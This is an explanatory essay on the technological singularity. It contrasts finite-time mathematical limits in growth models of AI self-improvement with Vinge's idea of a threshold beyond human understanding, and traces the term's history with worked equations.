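# The technological singularity: a mathematical limit or a threshold of human understanding

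## Where the idea comes from and how growth curves behave

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so capable or changes so fast that human life as people know it ends or becomes impossible for them to understand. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers, economists and the heads of AI companies have used the term, but not always to mean the same thing.

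In one meaning of the term, a singularity is a finite date at which some measure of capability goes to infinity. Suppose an AI system takes a year to design a successor twice as capable, that successor takes six months to do the same, the next takes three, and so on. The total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds two years. If the pattern holds, capability passes every finite number by the end of year two. Such a date is a limit, or finite-time singularity.

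The other meaning of the singularity is a threshold of incomprehension, the point at which humans can no longer understand what an AI system produces. Suppose a system writes correct mathematical proofs that get longer and stranger each year. Eventually no mathematician can follow them, even with years to study them. Both the proofs and the system's capability are still finite at that point.

Others think no moment on the curve deserves a name. They expect growth to continue, perhaps very fast, with each year looking much like the last to the people living through it.

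### The history of the word

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for technology is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial to his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and the sentence includes no date or mention of thinking machines.

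Both meanings are already there. Progress that accelerates towards a singularity brings to mind a curve such as 1/x, which runs to infinity as x falls to zero. If human affairs cannot continue as before, the way people live changes, but nothing has to become infinite.

The adjective "essential" complicates matters because it is a technical term in complex analysis, as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder points out in *What is a singularity?* (2014). Multiplying 1/x by x removes its infinity at zero, but multiplying by a power of x cannot remove an essential singularity. Her example is e^(−1/x). As x falls to zero from above, this function and all its derivatives go to zero rather than infinity, which leaves no nonzero terms for a series expansion that would extend the function past that point. Hossenfelder concludes that von Neumann probably meant a breakdown of prediction. Ulam offers some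 support for this a page later, where he compares von Neumann's way of forecasting political events to "analytic continuation", the procedure for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. A singularity blocks such an extension. Still, Ulam was writing an obituary, and one adjective is weak evidence that the technical meaning was intended.

The statistician Irving John Good (1966) proposed a mechanism, which Ulam's sentence lacks, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Later writers usually date the paper to 1965, and in a note reprinted in the blog post *Good 1964*, Good traced it to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design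 better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good gave no equation in this passage, and his definition is compatible with an explosion that stops at some high but finite level or one that, in theory, runs to infinity.

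Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "the Singularity" a name for the idea. According to the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled in 2001 that he had first spoken of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

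Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that becomes too advanced to foresee. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity is a mind smarter than any human one. He argued that people could not follow such a mind, which makes his singularity a threshold of human understanding.

### Nine meanings and three schools

*An overview of models of technological singularity*, which Anders Sandberg wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings the term had acquired.

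| Meaning | Claim | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
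| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
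| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time | "Few, if any" |

The mathematical limit is meaning I. Sandberg names one possible exception to his "few, if any", the physicist Frank Tipler. In Tipler's Omega Point theory, a collapsing universe reaches an infinite state of information at its end. Sandberg states the claim in terms of the rate of progress. A rate can become infinite while the quantity itself stays finite, but in the growth models people apply to technology, both usually become infinite at the same time.

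Meaning E is the closest to the threshold, but it is narrower. A person may be unable to predict a chess program's next move but still able to check, after the game, that the program won fairly.

A proof that nothing in nature becomes infinite would rule out only meaning I of the nine meanings of "technological singularity" in Sandberg's table, so it would not justify dismissing the whole subject as unphysical. Sandberg complains that people have dismissed it this way because the name led them to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one.

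He finds three main clusters in the list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he separated a modest "core" claim from a "strong" claim in each school.

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that let us forecast with fair precision when AI and other technologies will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky identifies with Vinge, is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that the future after such a mind appears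 is absolutely unpredictable. This rests on an analogy with chess. A person would have to play at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, and would likewise have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. The Intelligence Explosion school starts from Good's feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

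The strong claims conflict, although the core claims support one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The Event Horizon school's strong claim implies that nobody can make forecasts for 2099. The Intelligence Explosion school's strong claim implies that progress will be far above the old curve by then, because machine minds will set the pace instead of human ones.

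None of the three strong claims requires anything infinite. The chain reaction comes nearest, but it doesn't specify how long each round of improvements takes. If every improvement leads to an average of 1.1 others and each round takes a year, the number of improvements per round grows by 10 per cent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get a limit, the rounds must also shorten quickly enough.

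### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a limit is usually a value that a sequence approaches, as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach 1. In a finite-time singularity, the limit is a date. As that date approaches, the modelled quantity grows past every finite value, and its curve on a graph gets ever closer to a vertical line, called an asymptote, without touching it. A ceiling, by contrast, is a highest level at which growth flattens out.

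Three hypothetical capability measures all start at 1. The first grows linearly, gaining 1 every year. The second grows exponentially, doubling every year. The third grows hyperbolically, following the formula 10/(10 − t), where t is the time in years.

| Year | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 |
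| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.999 | 11 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no finite value |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | not defined by the model |

The exponential is enormous after twenty years but still finite on every date. The hyperbola stays low for most of its course. In year 9 it has only just caught up with the straight line and is about a fiftieth of the exponential, yet it reaches infinity a year later. The highest curve in year 5 is therefore not the one that becomes infinite.

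Doubling times show the difference better. The linear measure takes one year to double, then two, then four. The exponential takes one year every time. The hyperbolic measure takes 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and these intervals add up to 10 years. Doubling times can also be calculated from real data. MathBench, a teaching site of the University of Maryland, reports that a dollar bought 140 pixels of digital camera resolution in 1994 and 20,000 in 2005, adjusted for inflation. That is a 143-fold increase, or about 7.2 doublings in 11 years, so one doubling took about a year and a half.

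The equation dA/dt = kA^p generates all three curves. A is the capability measure, dA/dt is its rate of growth, k is a constant, and p is the growth exponent, which sets how strongly current capability affects further growth. Growth is linear when p = 0 and exponential when p = 1. The hyperbola in the table has p = 2 and k = 0.1. As Sandberg explains, A reaches infinity in finite time for any p above 1, but not for p = 1 or below.

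The exponent p can be only slightly above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is half as long at p = 2 and about 0.93 times as long at p = 1.1. Even at p = 1.1, the doubling times have a finite sum, roughly 15 times the first. If the first doubling took a year, the limit would be about 15 years away.

However, shrinking doubling times are not enough to give a curve a limit, meaning a date at which it becomes infinite. If successive doublings take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the fractions have no finite sum, so the curve never reaches a limit, although after ten years it has doubled more than 12,000 times and the measure is a number with some 3,700 digits. Growth that eventually exceeds every exponential is called super-exponential, and it may or may not have a limit. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg reports it, includes a rate of exponential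 growth that itself grows exponentially, which also produces a curve that is finite on every date.

Some economists exclude p > 1 from their models of knowledge because it would produce infinite knowledge in finite time, which they consider impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too strict. A model can fit present growth well but stop applying before the date when its curve becomes infinite, in which case the infinity is a sign that the growth regime will change.

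### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known advocate of accelerating change, wrote that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first and becomes explosive beyond "the knee of the curve". A blog post on his book, *singularity is near* (2005), argued that exponential curves have no knee.

The objection is easy to verify with a plot of 2^t. From year 0 to year 10, the curve stays near the bottom of the graph until it turns sharply upwards in the last two or three years. If the plot is extended to year 20, the value for year 10 is only about a thousandth of the graph's height, the old bend disappears into the flat part, and a new one appears near year 18. This happens because 2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t, so the two ten-year stretches look identical if the vertical axis is rescaled by 1,024. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios,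 the curve is a straight line with no bend. Any linear-scale chart of exponential growth that ends today will therefore seem to show a take-off today, a criticism made in the web essay *why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth*.

The position of the knee in an exponential curve depends on the unit of measurement. If the knee is defined as the point where the slope equals 1, 2^t reaches it about half a year after the start. Counting the same quantity in thousands moves the knee about ten years later. Changing the unit doesn't move the singularity of a hyperbola, because 10/(10 − t) goes to infinity in year 10 whether the quantity is counted in ones, thousands or millions.

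Any threshold on an exponential curve must come from something other than the curve. Imagine a system that writes one page of technical reports a day and doubles its daily output every year, and a reviewer who can check 100 pages a day. Output overtakes the reviewer after about 6.6 years. That date matters to the reviewer, but the curve doesn't change there, because the threshold is set by the reviewer's capacity. A second reviewer who works equally fast would postpone the date by exactly one year.

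### Singularities and event horizons

Much popular writing takes the word "singularity" from physics. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the singularity of a black hole is where the theory gives an infinite curvature of space-time and the paths of falling objects end. The event horizon is the boundary around it, and nothing inside that boundary, not even light, can get out. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon. A traveller who crosses it notices nothing special, as Hossenfelder explains, and the laws of physics still give predictions, but an observer who stays outside cannot see in. Most physicists, she adds, expect a quantum theory of gravity to remove the singularity, and a black hole without a singularity would still have a horizon.

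A limit therefore resembles the singularity, where a model returns infinity and is probably no longer true. A threshold of incomprehension is more like the horizon, because events continue beyond it but a particular observer can no longer see them. Popular accounts often swap the two. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* describes Vinge as comparing the arrival of superintelligence to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", but the edge is the horizon. Vinge's own *Omni* piece correctly put the singularity at the centre but used it to describe something impenetrable to outsiders, which is a property of the horizon. The two are easy to confuse because prediction fails at both. The theory gives no answer at the singularity, while at the horizon it gives one that an outside observer cannot check.

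In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) argues that the technological term comes from black holes, not mathematics, and he uses the event horizon to explain it. This account fits Vinge's 1983 use of the term, but it fits Ulam's "essential singularity", a phrase from mathematics, less well.

Leaders of the AI industry still mix the idea of a mathematical limit with that of a threshold of human understanding. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he went further in July 2026, saying "we are now in the singularity". Yet on the same occasion, according to *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* (The Indian Express), he described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping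 point. Altman cannot mean a mathematical limit, since an exponential curve has none. If he means a threshold, he needs a standard other than the curve to judge whether people have crossed it. Being able to do what once seemed a far-off dream is a different standard from being beyond human understanding.

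## The case for a literal limit

The case for a finite-time limit adds a timetable to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which explains only why AI systems might keep improving one another. If AI systems do the research that makes AI faster or cheaper, each improvement also shortens the wait for the next.

### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

An early model of this kind, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumes that the price of computing halves about every four years through the work of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. It then supposes that AI systems learn to do the same work and grow in number until there are as many of them as there are humans in that community. This doubles the research workforce, so the price should halve every two years. Cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, who bring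 the price down even faster.

Solomonoff put this into two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, humans and machines together, and x the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

In the first equation, R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, so the community grows as fast as the money can buy new machines. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. The constant a is about 0.173, which gives the familiar four-year doubling as long as c stays at 1. Together the two equations yield

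dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c grows at a rate proportional to c², its growth is hyperbolic (the case p = 2), and c goes to infinity at a finite date for any positive R. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and the limit comes after about 4½ years. At R = 0.1 it takes about 11 years, and at R = 0.01 about 21½. A budget a hundred times smaller therefore makes the time to the limit less than five times as long.

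He also estimated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million, and someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the infinite point about 11 years later. These figures assume that people know how to make such hardware think. Solomonoff estimated that the general theory of problem solving this would require could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years to develop.

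The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simpler version of the argument in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In his version, the artificial researchers become faster instead of more numerous. They need two years to double the speed of computers. Since they run on those computers, they then need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years.

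Both versions assume, generously, that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how far the link between research and speed can be relaxed before the limit disappears. He first assumed that each new unit of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a constant factor. He was thinking of independent inventions. If a better algorithm halves the computation a task needs and a better computer design gets twice the computation from the same number of components, together they make the machine four times as fast. Under this assumption, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, if a fixed number of unaided humans add knowledge at a steady rate, but it goes to infinity at a finite date if computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. A mixture of human and machine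 research also leads to a limit, and shortly before the end its curve could be mistaken for an ordinary exponential.

Moravec considered this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a growing stock of knowledge takes longer to search. So he let computer speed rise more slowly with knowledge. The limit disappeared, leaving exponential growth, when speed was proportional to knowledge, but it returned when speed was proportional to the square of knowledge. He noted that the square is plausible, since it results if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. So the limit doesn't require each discovery to multiply the speed of computers, only that speed rise somewhat faster than in proportion to knowledge.

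### From the growth exponent to a date

The equation dA/dt = kA^p covers all these cases, and solving it gives the date of the limit. The first step is to collect everything that contains A on one side:

A^(−p) dA = k dt

Adding up both sides from the start, when A equals A₀, to a later time t gives, for any p other than 1,

(A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = kt

If p is above 1, the exponent 1 − p is negative, so A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows. An infinite A therefore corresponds to a finite time:

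t* = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p−1))

If p is below 1, A^(1−p) grows without bound as A does, so A would take infinitely long to become infinite. At p = 1 the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

If p = 1.5, k = 0.2 per year and A₀ = 1, then t* = 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 years, and the curve is A = 1/(1 − t/10)². A reaches 4 after five years, 100 after nine and 10,000 after 9.9. The first doubling takes 2.9 years and each later one takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so together they also take 10 years. Restarting the calculation in year 5, with A₀ = 4, gives 1/(0.5 × 0.2 × 2) = 5 more years, and therefore the same date.

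The expression kA₀^(p−1) is the growth rate at the start, here 20 per cent a year. The time left is 1 divided by the product of this rate and p − 1, which gives 5 years if p = 2, 50 years if p = 1.1 and 500 years if p = 1.01. Moravec (2003) found the same behaviour in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, where the limit moves further into the future as the exponent falls towards 1 but never quite disappears. Forecasters can estimate the current growth rate from recent data. The date depends heavily on the exponent, which is much harder to measure because it shows only in how the growth rate changes.

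A power of A is also only one possible growth law. For any law dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years, so the time to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards. If that integral is finite, A reaches infinity in finite time and there is a limit. Moravec tried a law only slightly faster than proportional, x(1 + log x), and got an exponential of an exponential, which does not reach infinity in finite time. Squaring the logarithm restored the limit. A literal limit therefore requires feedback that stays above this narrow border as A grows, and any power even slightly above 1 does.

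### A model with two stages

Humans still do much of AI research, so a model of the coming decades also has to cover the time before machines take over that work. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) first defines a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. The strong singularity is what this report calls a limit.

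His model has two stages. While humans design AI, the relative growth rate of A is proportional to human intelligence I, which stays constant, so A grows exponentially, with dA/dt = kIA. Once A reaches I, it makes more sense for AI to do the designing. A then replaces I in the equation, which becomes dA/dt = kA². The two expressions are equal when A = I, so the relative growth rate doesn't jump at the switch, but it rises from then on.

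For A, Kendiukhov used processor performance, which he assumed doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of about 46 per cent a year (compounded continuously). For I, he compared a median estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^19 operations per second, with the 10^17 of the supercomputer Summit, which makes humans 100 times as intelligent as machines. Performance that doubles every 18 months grows 100-fold in 9.97 years. In the second stage p = 2, and the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, or 2.16 years. The two stages take about 12 years in total, which, counted from 2019, puts the strong singularity around 2030.

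These inputs are old, and processor speed is at best a crude measure of intelligence. Kendiukhov offers the numbers as an illustration and regards the date as a lower bound. They are useful for showing the mechanism, in which a decade of ordinary exponential growth is followed by a limit about two years after the handover. His estimates of the brain's speed range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. With the highest estimate, the first stage lasts about 40 years. With the lowest, Summit had already overtaken the brain, so the weak singularity had already happened. The second stage would last 2.16 years in either case, because its length depends only on p and the growth rate at the handover. With the same growth rate and p = 1.1, it would last nearly 22 years.

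In the first stage of Kendiukhov's model, human engineers set the pace and computing grows exponentially. The past decades of exponential growth, with no sign of a hyperbola, are therefore consistent with a limit. The same trend would also precede an exponential second stage, so it is evidence neither for nor against a limit. He expects the handover between stages to be gradual in practice, and an early sign of it would be a growth curve that begins to bend upwards on a logarithmic scale.

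Random variation makes that sign harder to read. When Kendiukhov added random shocks to the hyperbolic stage, runs with identical settings exploded after about 25 to 200 periods, and some hadn't exploded when the simulation ended at 200. Strong shocks also made a hyperbolic curve look exponential. A precise forecast of the date would therefore be unreliable even if the equation were right.

### How economists reach the same equation

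A limit can arise even if AI does not redesign itself. Kendiukhov also considers a case in which AI and economic output each grow at a rate proportional to the product of the two. Neither would explode if the other stayed constant, but when both grow, each grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own square.

Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and ideas has the same structure. As Sandberg sets it out, technology A grows in proportion both to itself and to the population L, because more people have more ideas and new ideas build on old ones: dA/dt = BLA, where B is a constant. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. Combining the two gives

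dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α] L²

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra workers run into diminishing returns. This is p = 2 again, with population in place of computing power, and both population and technology go to infinity at a finite date. Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population over the last million years and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population, as the equation requires.

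That record is the best historical support for hyperbolic growth in anything close to an economy, but the pattern held only until about 1970, when world population began to fall below the curve. In Kremer's terms, extra output no longer led to extra people, which broke the feedback loop. Artificial researchers could restore it. A company can copy a trained AI system for as long as it has hardware to run the copies, so more output could again produce more researchers. Capital may play a similar part. Sandberg describes an extension of Kremer's model in which past knowledge and capital together can produce a limit even when the population is fixed.

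Most economists have preferred models with stronger diminishing returns. In the model Charles Jones published in 1995, knowledge, A, grows according to dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 because ideas become harder to find. Since the exponent of A is below 1, knowledge grows more slowly than exponentially when the number of researchers is fixed. It grows exponentially in Jones's model only because the number of researchers does too.

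According to Ord, Davidson and colleagues (2026) apply the Jones equation to AI that can do research as well as a human. They let A stand for the computational efficiency of that AI, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. The number of artificial researchers is then the computing power C multiplied by A. Replacing L with CA turns the equation into

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

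so the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. If C stays constant, there is a limit whenever λ is greater than β, in other words whenever the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is the strongest argument economics offers for a limit, because it starts from a model that Jones designed around diminishing returns. Ord adds that the model might understate the possible growth. It counts only more copies of AI at the same level, while real systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

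### Estimates for software research

Whether p exceeds 1 for AI research is partly an empirical question. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to answer it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. All progress would then have to come from software, meaning better algorithms, training methods, data and ways of using a model.

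They introduce the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes three papers, which the two researchers write in a month and a half. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long, and the efficiency curve has a vertical asymptote 8 months after the start. If each doubling takes three times as many papers, the doublings last 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. The border between these two outcomes is at twice as many papers, where every doubling takes 2 months and growth is exponential.

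Eth and Davidson summarise this race in one number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In their examples, the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. At r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total.

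Suppose that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Efficiency is then cumulative effort raised to the power r, and effort accumulates in proportion to efficiency, so the growth exponent is p = 2 − 1/r. When r is 1, p is also 1, as expected, and p stays below 2 however large r is.

Estimating r requires the growth rates of software efficiency and of the research effort behind it. The best-documented case is computer vision, where Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, Epoch estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates for other fields too. The last column gives the result of applying the formula above to each estimate.

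| Field | Estimate of r | Growth exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 |

Five of the six estimates of r are above 1, but the evidence behind them is uneven. The estimate for algorithms in general is a median improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by growth in effort of about 7 per cent. Eth and Davidson inferred the growth in effort from American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they advise treating the result with particular caution. They consider computer vision the most important of these fields because it is closest to modern AI, but its range includes values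 below 1. Counting researchers also leaves out any change in their ability. For language models, the systems most likely to do the automated research, Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch, which suggested that r is at least as high as in vision.

Two adjustments raise the estimate. The vision data cover only training efficiency, which is multiplied by gains from techniques applied after training and from making models run faster. The data also leave out most of the abilities that new systems have and old ones lacked entirely. Eth and Davidson think each adjustment might as much as double r, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole.

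They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing fast. Researchers use computing power to run experiments, and some discoveries may work only at scales that nobody could reach before. Part of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore be due to hardware growth, which stops in their scenario. They argue that more efficient software partly makes up for this, because each experiment needs less computing power and a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. They add that researchers can often predict the behaviour of a large model from small ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

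The adjusted range includes very different outcomes. At r = 0.5, the growth exponent is 0 and software improves at a constant rate. At r = 2, the exponent is 1.5, as in the worked example above, and if the first doubling took a month, the limit would be about three and a half months away. A limit is therefore a serious possibility in this model, but the estimates are too rough to show that it is the more likely outcome. Eth and Davidson think accelerating progress is at least decently likely under these conditions, but say that nobody can be confident either way.

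### What the infinite point stands for

Ord is not sure that anyone who builds such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for growth by a factor of at least 100 in the last 11 years of his scenario. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches whatever physical limit the hardware imposes.

Modellers use the equation anyway because, as Sandberg argued, the infinity can be a sign that the growth regime will change. In support, he cited a 2001 paper in which the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to world population, economic output and financial indices. They wrote that singularities are idealisations that do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compared the singular date to the critical point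 of a phase transition, such as water boiling.

The worked example with p = 1.5 shows why such a date can be useful. Suppose that growth follows the curve until it hits a ceiling. It would reach a ceiling of 10,000 times the starting level after 9.9 years, and a ceiling of 100 million times the starting level after 9.999 years. The second ceiling is 10,000 times higher than the first, but growth reaches it only about five weeks later. With exponential growth of 20 per cent a year, the gap would be 46 years. Somebody who trusts the hyperbola can therefore say when growth must change without knowing how high it will get. This works only if the equation stays accurate until shortly before the ceiling, and Ord, for one, doubts that real research cycles can become short enough for that.

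Kendiukhov defends the strong definition on logical grounds. People disagree about how to measure intelligence and which value of A counts as human level, so they will also disagree about when a weak singularity has happened. A measure that goes to infinity passes every value on the way, including whichever one is chosen as human level. A strong singularity therefore implies every weak singularity defined as reaching some level of A.

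The implication is sound, but it depends on the curve reaching infinity, which the modellers don't expect. If growth stops at a ceiling, the curve passes only the thresholds below it, so the location of each threshold matters again. It also matters what A measures. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, A is efficiency, and even an unlimited number of human-level researchers might never produce an idea that humans cannot understand.

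## The case for a threshold where human understanding fails

There can be a threshold beyond which humans no longer understand technological change, even if nothing ever approaches infinity. Vinge made the best-known argument for such a threshold, and Kurzweil explained most clearly how it differs from a mathematical limit.

### Vinge's comparison with other animals

Vinge's 1993 essay begins with the claim that technology will soon produce minds greater than human ones. He saw four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain, so the argument doesn't depend on AI alone.

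Once such minds drive research, progress speeds up. They can make still more intelligent minds in less time than it took to make the first ones, which is Good's feedback loop again. Vinge called the result an "exponential runaway", but even literal exponential growth remains finite at any finite time.

Vinge also drew an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution in the real world. Humans can try out actions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would create a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a talk, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to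 a flatworm.

The comparison between humans and dogs is the strongest part of the case because it describes a boundary that already exists. The finite difference between a human brain and a dog's is enough that no dog will ever understand a mortgage.

Vinge concluded that people will have to discard their models of the world. This would be a threshold for human understanding only if people also couldn't understand the replacements. Physicists discarded Newton's theory of gravity for Einstein's, for example, but students now learn Einstein's. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) reports that characters in Vinge's *Across Realtime* describe the singularity as a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must take over, and "those new models are beyond our intelligence".

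Vinge's later wording was more cautious. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea, and thirteen did, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). An open debate on a mailing list followed. In a message to the list, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The second point is easier to defend than the line from the novel, because progress can be less understandable without being beyond all understanding.

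In the evolutionary comparison, machines gain speed, but a flatworm that thought a million times faster still wouldn't appreciate opera. The argument therefore also needs the feedback loop, in which fast minds would have time to design minds of a different kind. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that they would succeed. Vinge acknowledged this, writing that he had "only analogies to point to" for what happens in the months after the singularity.

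### How Vinge's dates stand

Vinge's essay opens with the prediction that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge also gave a date range, 2005 to 2030.

Vinge based this prediction largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range falls just inside theirs. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, the singularity might never happen.

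Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, reprinted the essay with comments he had added in 2003, including one in which he said his range of years for the singularity was still reasonable. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, again stood by those years when friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule.

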